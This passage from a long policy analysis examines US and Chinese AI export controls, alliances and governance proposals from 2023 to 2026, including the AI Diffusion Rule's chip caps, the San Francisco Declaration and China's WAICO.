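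Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio want to export AI partly to stop rivals from making America's allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology". Allies' dependence on American technology would also give Washington leverage over them. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed to the tension between publicly calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. He wrote that foreign governments were already anxious about relying on American cloud providers and worried that Washington would use its leverage over technology as it had over trade. He thought partnerships that protected their sovereignty would work better than expecting outright dependence.

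The plan also proposes that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency. This is a sensible precaution for the United States, but it gives allies a practical reason to worry. An allied government that rents capacity from the same companies might have to wait behind the American military, perhaps during a war that threatens the ally too.

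The most generous part of the plan is in the chapter on innovation, rather than the one on allies. There, the officials encourage American companies to release open-weight models, which people in other countries could use without their governments joining an alliance. Their motive is partly strategic, since they want models "founded on American values" to become global standards. They leave the decision to each developer, so the government isn't promising that any particular model will be available.

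### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The administration began to build a formal coalition in December 2025 with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. The name echoes phrases like Pax Romana, which usually describe a peace kept by one dominant power. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed the founding declaration with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel, according to VOA (2026). The State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could exploit it to pressure other countries. It also said the initiative wasn't meant to isolate anyone.

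In November 2026, a few days before Trump was due to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were the five from the founding ceremony plus the United Kingdom, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

Each member gets help from the others against economic coercion, disrupted supplies and "non-market policies", a phrase that usually refers to China's support for its own industries. The members also aim to protect private investment and a "level playing field". In return, they agree to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security, and to protect the ports, power supplies, communications and computer networks that AI depends on. These duties are mutual on paper, which makes the declaration fairer than the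 Action Plan's list of demands. But VOA's account of the declaration mentions no guarantee of a supply of chips or models, a share of the profits or a vote on how American companies and the American military use AI.

Amodei's entente would admit countries that reject AI-powered repression, whereas Washington seems to have chosen its partners mainly for what they contribute to the supply chain. Two of the nine, Qatar and the UAE, are not democracies. South Korea signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands did not, although their chip companies also give them bargaining power.

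China objected to the group. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groups. The group includes both Gulf monarchies and parliamentary democracies, so the complaint about ideology is hard to apply. Her complaint about exclusivity has more force, because one of the group's main purposes is to keep certain technologies from outsiders.

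### Super intelligence and self-policing

By the time of the San Francisco Declaration, the executive branch had stopped using the term "AI". On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs officials to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the order doesn't apply to older documents and leaves it to Congress to change the statutory definition. The White House wanted a name that captured the technology's "rapidly advancing capabilities". The new name makes official statements harder to interpret. An official who says that America leads the world in super intelligence might mean only that it has the best chatbots, but a foreign reader could reasonably think the official is claiming something much closer to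 a decisive advantage.

On the same day Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them if they don't;
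- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the internal team and the auditor.

Trump called this "self-policing". The accord has no legal force, and its signatories say only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

Even if every company kept every commitment, the four layers would do little to limit how anyone used a decisive advantage. They cover models that malfunction or help someone make a weapon. A company could pass all its audits and still use its model to drive competitors out of business, and the US government could use the same model to coerce another country. None of the layers gives the public a share of the profits or foreign governments a say. The board committee might object to a plan that looked too dangerous, but its job under the accord is to oversee safety controls, not to decide how much power the company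 should have.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. Trump told them to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. He didn't mention allied governments, although the administration had spent more than a year asking them to join an AI alliance.

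Trump addressed other countries directly on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to a translated account by Interfax-Ukraine, which draws on Fox News, he said that Americans had just invented SI and that it opened up extraordinary opportunities for prosperity and growth for people all over the world. This is broader than the Action Plan's golden age for Americans, but it is a prediction about the technology. He didn't commit the United States to sharing the prosperity, and he didn't offer anyone a fund, a price or a guaranteed supply.

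He was much more definite about control. He admitted that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management, but said the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation, or anything else that could control or restrain SI, and would not let it happen. Read literally, this rules out the international organisation that Altman and Pachocki proposed in June, which would be able to slow frontier development. It doesn't rule out all cooperation. American and Chinese officials were working on ways to warn each other about AI accidents, which each government could do without giving up any decisions about its own AI.

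### Ordinary competition or lasting superiority

The policy can be read as ordinary competition. On this reading, the US government wants American companies to sell more than Chinese ones and its armed forces to remain the strongest, as they have been for decades, and "dominance" is just this administration's preferred word for success. Trump also created a National Energy Dominance Council, and few people take its name to mean that he plans to control other countries' energy producers.

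The Action Plan mostly supports this reading. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio describe its goals as "near-term", and much of it concerns permits, power lines and training for electricians. In Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, someone who helped draft the plan recalls asking what the government should do today "with the tools we have in front of us now". The officials identify slow adoption by large organisations, not a lack of better models, as the main obstacle to benefiting fully from AI, which suggests they expected AI to spread gradually through the economy. They don't discuss AI systems that take over AI research, the usual reason for thinking a small lead could become decisive.

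They also seem to expect rivals to stay close, so they are probably not counting on a permanent lead. When they explain why the government should test American models for dangers, they write that the risks are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future".

The other reading is that Washington wants lasting superiority over everyone. Asia Times read the Action Plan this way and described its vision as a world controlled by American technology. The evidence for this reading is mainly in the wording. Trump wants to achieve and maintain "unchallenged" dominance. Hegseth describes a race that continues for the foreseeable future, the alliance is supposed to be "enduring", and allies are supposed to accept all future export controls. A truly unchallenged technological position might well amount to a decisive AI advantage. In his Shenzhen speech, Trump also refused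 to let any outside body restrain the technology.

The officials' favourite comparison, the space race, leaves open whether winning would give the United States power over other countries. "We want the United States to win that race," Sacks said when the plan came out, as quoted in AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025). The space race had a clear finish line, the Moon landing. After the Americans reached it, the Soviet Union still had its own space programme and nuclear weapons, so the victory brought prestige but no power to override anyone. If winning the AI race is like that, other countries have little to fear from it. But the Action Plan doesn't name any achievement that would end the AI race, and a country that has to maintain its dominance must keep competing indefinitely.

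For now, both readings imply nearly the same actions. Whether a government wanted market share and security or permanent superiority, it would build data centres, export AI to its friends and keep the best chips from its adversaries. The actions would differ only once the United States was far ahead. A government that wanted market share and security could then safely relax its controls or negotiate limits that also applied to itself, while one that wanted permanent superiority would keep its rivals from catching up.

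The ordinary reading is probably closer to what most officials meant in 2025. They were writing industrial and security policy in grand language, and there is little sign that they had thought about a decisive advantage. But their wording may matter more than their intent. If American AI pulled far ahead, an official who followed the policy literally would have instructions to sustain and enhance the lead, and none to share control of it or stop.

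None of these texts contains a plan for what would follow victory. They don't specify what China would have to do to get the export controls lifted, or what the United States would refrain from doing to a country that could no longer resist it. Amodei's strategy is vague in places but includes an offer to adversaries that stop competing, while the Action Plan treats adversaries only as countries to keep out. Biden's objectives also had no end point for the American lead, though he asked for guidance on engaging competitors.

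In July 2025, the three officials could have excused the gap by saying that they were planning for the next few years. That excuse is weaker after an order that announces an "era of super intelligence". The Super Intelligence Force could fill this gap in its report, but Trump asked for an account of risks and opportunities, and he described the Force's purpose as keeping America in front.

A written plan wouldn't bind future presidents, who could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI. Other countries also couldn't enforce it in court if it contained the usual clause, found in both Biden's memorandum and Trump's first order, that it creates no legal rights against the United States. Foreigners, unlike Americans, couldn't vote against a president who broke his promises to them. Still, a plan might reduce the risk of the pre-emptive attack that Patell and Guest describe.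 A rival looking for reassurance in the current texts would learn that the United States intends to be unchallenged, but not how it would then treat other countries.

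## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set numerical limits on how many AI chips companies could send to most countries. The Biden administration issued it through the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. A president can call for American leadership in AI without deciding how much AI Brazil or Poland should have, but officials writing an export regulation have to decide, because companies need to know where they may send chips and how many.

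The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. Companies didn't have to comply until 15 May, so Donald Trump's officials would have had to enforce it and deal with the complaints. That makes the rule weaker evidence than it looks of what the Biden administration would actually have done. But the Bureau had spent a year studying the question with the defence, energy and state departments and the intelligence agencies, so the numbers in the rule probably reflect what that administration wanted.

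### Three groups of countries

The Bureau required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then made exceptions that sorted the world into three groups.

The rule gave the best terms to eighteen partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy the best chips without a licence once they certified that they wouldn't pass the chips on. To qualify, a country needed controls against diversion (resale or smuggling to a forbidden buyer). It also needed companies likely to use AI in ways that served the shared security and diplomatic aims of the United States and its partners.

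The rule was strictest for Macau and for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau kept its already strict limits on chip sales to them.

The middle group was every other country, including India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Poland and the Gulf monarchies. Buyers there could place small orders without a licence, or apply for a licence, which the Bureau would normally grant until the country reached a cap and refuse afterwards. They could also buy from an approved data-centre operator or become one. "Universal" approval was for companies from the United States and the 18 partners, and let them build anywhere outside the embargoed group. "National" approval was also open to companies from the middle group, but covered one country at a time. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial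 Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), approved operators' chips did not count towards the country cap.

### The caps in Nvidia chips

The Bureau set its limits in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing the country cap of 790 million by 15,800 gives 50,000 chips, and the other limits can be converted the same way.

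| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, total for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One nationally approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

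For comparison, xAI's Colossus 2 was first in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of operating AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the site could power about 675,000 of them. A middle-group country's three-year cap was therefore about 7% of what one American company could run at a single site. The true share is probably smaller, because newer chips do more work per kilowatt.

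A country with two nationally approved operators could have hosted 640,000 H100s beyond the cap by 2027. But the Bureau chose whom to approve, and it set each operator's allowance so that its cluster of chips would be "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the size needed for the most advanced models. This is a rare case of a government publishing the size of the lead it wants. Anthropic later argued for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, whereas the Bureau's 12 months applied to countries on good terms with the United States.

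A country without an approved operator would have fallen further behind over time. In early 2025 its cap was a quarter larger than one operator's allowance, but by 2027 the allowance would have grown eightfold, leaving the cap at less than a sixth of it.

### Keeping capacity at home

The Bureau also limited how much computing power American companies could move abroad. A company headquartered in the United States with universal approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the country. It could put no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

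For example, an American company with a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, including up to 70,000 in Indonesia. Indonesia's own cap was lower than 70,000, so the largest collection of AI chips in many middle-group countries might have belonged to an American company.

### Closed models and American law

The Bureau also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model, meaning one whose weights are not published, if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could store such weights abroad without a licence if they followed security rules and kept the weights out of the embargoed countries. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence for any company based elsewhere.

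The control also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so even a middle-group country that reached the frontier would have had limited control over its own models. For example, an Indian company that trained a closed frontier model on Nvidia chips in Mumbai would have needed an American licence to copy the weights to a data centre in Singapore, and the Bureau would normally have refused.

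Open-weight models were exempt because the Bureau judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for now. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, since there was little reason to steal them when a better model could be downloaded. The strictness of the control therefore depended partly on which open models other developers released. If a Chinese developer had released a strong open model, for example, American companies would have been free to export less powerful closed ones.

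### Use for most countries, the frontier for a few

The rule put no new limits on using American models through apps or online interfaces, so users in most of the world, such as a hospital in Jakarta, could still have used an American company's best model. The Bureau also wanted middle-group countries to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". But only the United States and 18 others could count on enough chips to build a rival to the best American models.

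The Bureau was vaguer about the benefits. It expected AI to help with medicines, education and climate modelling worldwide, and repeated America's commitment to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, promised to "broadly share the benefits with partner countries", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). But the Bureau didn't set a price, create a fund or guarantee anyone a supply of AI services, so American companies could still have cut off an individual customer in a city such as Jakarta.

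It is unclear whether the Bureau wanted the middle group to stay behind permanently. It described "staged, responsible diffusion", in which experts would study the dangers of each generation of models before the weights and large clusters spread. On this account, a 12-month delay is a safety measure, and every country eventually gets what the leaders had a year earlier. But the delay would have applied to each new generation, and the Bureau provided for an annual review of the limits but gave no end date. If small leads in AI grow as AI takes over AI research, a year's delay might have left India unable to catch up, a possibility the Bureau doesn't discuss.

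### The authors' reasons

The AI Diffusion Rule gave three main reasons for its export policy. First, it said that every export of advanced chips or model weights, even to an ally, carried some risk of theft. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and a thief who copied a model's weights once could send them anywhere. Second, it said that the full benefits of AI would be impossible without large exports, because foreign companies would find uses that American ones missed. Third, it said that national security required the United States to keep its technological lead.

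The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said more bluntly that it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology" and essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The limit of 50% abroad served the first aim, and the exceptions for approved operators served the second. The two aims conflict somewhat, because customers who can't get enough American chips may look for other suppliers.

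### Objections from Nvidia, Europe and the middle group

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that it would do nothing for American security. Its vice-president for government affairs wrote that America wins "by sharing our technologies with the world". He meant selling them, and Nvidia stood to lose sales under the rule. Still, he had a point that buyers turned away by American companies would give their money and loyalty to other suppliers.

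The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy chips without limits. The partner list included only 10 of the EU's 27 members. This was awkward for a single market, because a German company could buy freely while its Polish competitor might have to wait for a licence.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the rule would heavily burden Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Malaysia had been on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. CSIS also expected capped countries to rely more on open models, which China publishes more of than any other country, so a rule meant to secure the American lead might help China create an alternative. This is plausible but untested,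 because the government never enforced the rule.

### Rescission and bargaining with the Gulf

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. It complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, the Bureau returned to its pre-2025 licence requirements, which applied to roughly 40 countries.

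Trump preferred to bargain with governments one at a time, starting with the Gulf states he was visiting that week. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), home of the Stargate UAE data-centre project, later received its own export-control status. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the Bureau moved the UAE to a more trusted group in July 2026, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent diversion. UAE government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, could then receive advanced chips there without individual licences.

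G42, the UAE's best-known AI company, and its subsidiary Core42 got the same treatment for 270 days. After that, they must either become "U.S. companies" to keep it or win approval case by case. Even with these conditions, the UAE got far better terms than the Diffusion Rule would have given it by default.

### H200 sales to China

Trump also relaxed the limits on China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips for China. The bureau would now judge each application on its merits. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but more memory.

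The conditions in the Federal Register limited a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of its shipments of that chip to American users. Sales also couldn't use up factory capacity that American customers needed. If Nvidia sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could seek licences to send 500,000 to China. That is ten times what India could have bought in three years under its country cap in the Diffusion Rule.

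Chinese companies ordered few of the chips. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. Even so, the licences show that Trump's government was willing to sell its main rival a large amount of computing power as long as American customers came first and got better chips.

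### The restrictions of November 2026

The Bureau formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, in a new rule that tightened controls on China again. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they couldn't legally import. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

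Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. This is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre operator also needs the Bureau's permission if it starts renting out its existing chips to Chinese companies on this scale.

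The Bureau also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought there was a high risk that the chips would be diverted. The Commerce Department warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerated evasion.

### What outlived the change of administration

The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) compares the new controls with the old ones in its title, but they differ a good deal.

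| Subject | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Policy by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for friendly countries | Licence everywhere, with exceptions for 18 partners and caps for the middle group | Licence for about 45 countries and for data centres serving Chinese companies; no general caps |
| Chips for China | Presumption of refusal | H200 and weaker chips case by case |
| American companies' capacity abroad | At most 50% | No fixed limit |
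| Closed model weights | Licence above 10^26 operations | No standing control |
| Renting chips to foreign companies | Partner-country buyers had to promise not to rent out enough to train a frontier model to companies based outside the partner group | Licence when the customer is from China or another embargoed country |

The rule's most lasting aim was to have the world use American AI. Trump's White House order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, sought to have American technology, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide" to secure "our continued technological dominance". This restates Biden's idea of American rails in stronger language. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* describes the resulting export programme as in some ways an alternative to the diffusion framework, but one that relies entirely on promotion.

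Both governments also preferred American companies to run the machines abroad. In the five newly restricted countries, companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence, though they must file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Biden's officials also wanted at least half of those companies' computing power to be in the United States, while Trump's seem to care more about who owns and uses it. Giving less weight to location is riskier if AI becomes decisive, because a host government could seize a data centre on its territory, as Amodei has warned.

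The attempt to keep friendly countries a year behind did not last. At the end of 2026, no general American rule limited how close Poland or India could come to the frontier. Trump's officials may have thought they gave up little by dropping the caps, because few such countries could catch up anyway. The US government could also still intervene over particular models, as it did when it froze Anthropic's most powerful ones in June 2026.

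For middle-group countries, the change brought the chance of more chips but less certainty about getting them. On 15 November 2026, the State Department announced that Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The next day, the Bureau put Singapore on its list of diversion risks. The Diffusion Rule had set Singapore's allowance up to 2027, but that assurance lasted only four months. Under the new rule, the commerce secretary can add more countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

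## China's promise of equal access to AI

In November 2026 the US government imposed new chip licence requirements on five countries because it thought smuggling was likely. Three of them, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, had joined four months earlier an AI organisation that China founded. Governments like theirs now have two offers to weigh. American companies sell better chips, but the US government has repeatedly changed the terms of sale since January 2025, while China promises every country an equal right to AI.

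### The initiative of 2023

Xi Jinping announced this promise on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) contains the full text and centres on the claim that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system.

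An equal right to develop AI does not guarantee equal access to it. If Chad has this right, nobody may stop it from trying, but nobody has to sell it chips, lend it engineers or connect its data centre to a power supply. China goes further in the next sentence, where it calls for countries to share AI knowledge and make AI available to the public "under open-source terms", which would give people real access and some control.

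The clauses differ a lot in whose behaviour they would change.

| What China asks for | Whose conduct it concerns |
|---|---|
| Respect for other countries' sovereignty and laws when supplying them with AI | Any supplier, including China |
| A "prudent and responsible" attitude to military AI | All countries, "especially major countries", so including China |
| AI that always remains under human control | AI developers everywhere |
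| Shared knowledge and open-source AI | Everyone in general, with no amount or date |
| Assistance to developing countries | Nobody in particular |
| No ideological lines or exclusive groups that obstruct others' AI | Mainly the United States and its allies |
| No disruption of the AI supply chain through monopolies or unilateral coercion | Mainly the United States, though China also controls parts of that chain |

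Most of the sentences begin with "we should", and "we" means all countries. Where "we" means China alone, the verbs are "call on", "welcome", "suggest", "support" and "oppose". China therefore makes very few commitments that another government could later check. The two most pointed clauses, on exclusive groups and coercion, describe what China wanted the United States to stop doing.

These rights also belong to states. China opposes using AI to intervene in another country's "social systems and social order", which would rule out Amodei's idea of AI services that dictators couldn't block. The clauses on sovereignty don't prohibit a government from using AI to watch its own citizens, although China mentions privacy and individual rights elsewhere in the text.

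If China held a decisive AI advantage and followed its own statements literally, it couldn't obstruct other countries' AI development, and it would favour publishing its technology, which would soon erode the advantage. No official American text would require as much of the United States. But China doesn't discuss the possibility of gaining such an advantage itself, and it names nobody who could hold it to its word. The closest it comes to doing so is supporting UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

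### What changed in the later plans

In July 2025 China published a longer plan with 13 points, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (full text from the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, 2025). In it China calls AI "an international public good" and says it wants to help the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". The plan drops the earlier references to equal rights to develop AI and to exclusive groups.

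China also qualifies its promise by calling for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" without saying who decides what is sensitive. Governments that restrict exports nearly always call the restricted goods sensitive, so the US Commerce Department could accept this wording without lifting any chip controls, and China could accept it and still withhold whatever it liked.

The plan comes closer to giving China a duty where China encourages "leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure and joint laboratories with developing countries, train their people, and develop datasets with them. That phrase could describe few countries besides the United States and China. But China only encourages this help, and sets no budget or target for it.

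Two months later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), which lists five areas where countries should apply AI: public services, science, industry, culture and education. Its suggestions include bringing telemedicine to remote regions and shortening research cycles. Each country would run its own campaign, adapted to its conditions. China has a domestic programme with nearly the same name, so the initiative is partly an invitation to follow China's example. It covers access to AI and its benefits, but gives no one a say over how Chinese developers build their models.

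China devoted one sentence to military AI in 2023, and neither of its 2025 texts addresses it. The omission is normal for documents about development, but it means the later promises don't cover the armed forces, which a state with a decisive AI advantage might well use to override its rivals.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025. Preparations were still under way in June 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), and 28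 other states signed the same day. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that WAICO is outside the UN system, though the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony.

More states signed within weeks. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 signatories. Sixteen are in Asia (where it includes Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. By August Wang put the number at 38, and his ministry's spokesman gave the same figure in November, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

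No member of the G7 or the EU has signed. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not signed either, although they belong with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Anna Sytnik, a Russian member of a BRICS expert council, gives this list in her September opinion piece *Интеллектуальное большинство*. She thinks India would rather be the one to speak for the Global South, but might join if members turned out to have real influence.

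The organisation may not legally exist yet, because the agreement takes effect only after three ratifications. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first to ratify, and Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported that the Russian government accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so 26 November may be only the date of the decree.

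The lawyer Magliveras (2026), who has reviewed the treaty article by article, describes a body made up of a council and a secretariat. It covers only civilian AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, support open-source development, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards.

Each state has one vote in the council. Members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With all 38 signatories as members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes could then be enough. China would have no veto. Magliveras worries that if only three states had ratified, one vote might carry a decision. This could happen only if one member of a two-member meeting abstained, since two-thirds of two votes means both. But he is right that the body, despite having "World" in its name, could start work with only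 China, Russia and one other state.

The organisation's members vote only on its own business, and none of its listed functions would let Kenya and Brazil decide what DeepSeek trains or what the Chinese army deploys. Even so, on paper this plan shares control more equally than any other official statement so far. The American-led San Francisco Declaration, as reported, gives its signatories no vote on AI.

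China also has influence beyond its vote. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and Sytnik points out that the organization has no permanent independent scientific body, no limit on the share of funding that can come from one donor, and no compulsory public register of donations. Members cannot take a dispute to binding arbitration, but they can ask for consultations or leave with a year's notice.

The treaty doesn't forbid members from joining rival groups. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of WAICO in July. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that states joining the competing Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition. If Washington acted on that warning, China's complaint about exclusive groups would be stronger.

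### What China tells its own readers

Chinese officials write about AI more competitively at home. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's goals were for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It described AI as a new focus of international competition in which China should build a first-mover advantage.

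Open source was also one of that plan's basic principles, five years before the United States began its broad chip controls. This suggests that China's interest in openness began before it ran short of chips. Under the same principle, however, the State Council wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results with each other.

*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026), a report from Fudan University, describes the approach of China's 2026–2030 five-year plan as coordinated innovation in models, chips, cloud infrastructure and applications. A country that made all of these itself would be much safer from American pressure. It would also have less to lose by breaking its promises to other countries, since they could withhold less from it.

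Chinese military writers call warfare "intelligentized" when AI helps to find targets, advise commanders and run unmanned weapons. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi told the party congress to speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Elsa Kania, an American analyst, studied Chinese military writing in 2017 and found that some writers imagined a battlefield "singularity", when people could no longer keep up with the speed of machine decisions.

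Most of this doesn't contradict the promises made abroad. China can advance its own AI without holding anyone else back, although only one country can be the main centre of innovation. A government can also share medical AI with Zambia while building drone swarms for itself. Putin's comparison of AI with nuclear technology fits China as well, since he too seemed to be offering the civilian part. The United States similarly sells AI to allies while pursuing military dominance.

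Civilian and military AI are harder to separate than nuclear reactors and warheads. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an air-defence network. If China's best models became powerful enough to matter militarily, it would have to choose between its open-source promise and its military programme. Because the promise is qualified by the word "non-sensitive", China could choose the military programme without formally breaking the promise.

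### How China has behaved

The best evidence for the promise is the number of capable open-weight models that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, have given away. Yao describes a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, that runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips. China can't take back weights that Malaysians already have, whereas OpenAI's promise of a personal AGI for everyone doesn't include weights that people could keep.

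But the companies decided to publish their models, and they had commercial reasons. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that open models let Chinese developers win users quickly where cost matters more than a slightly higher benchmark score. Releasing open models undercuts American rivals' prices, but it also costs the Chinese companies revenue, because nobody can charge much for a model that others may run for free. She sees "almost no visible profit" and doubts that they can afford to keep competing.

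China's policy of publishing models openly is fragile because each new model needs a new decision to publish, and companies that need revenue may decide against it. In September 2025, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, only as a service, while it continued to publish smaller ones. One model is weak evidence of a trend, and Meta moved in the same direction for a while without the Chinese government's involvement. If more Chinese developers keep their best models closed, it will be hard to tell whether the government wanted this or only allowed it.

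China's direct offers are smaller but easier to check. At the July conference Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, centres for applying AI with regional organisations, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. If only the other 37 signatories shared the places, each would get about 135. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank CEIAS, suspects that WAICO mostly brings together things China was already doing with these countries one by one, though that would not make the weather warnings less useful to the people who receive them.

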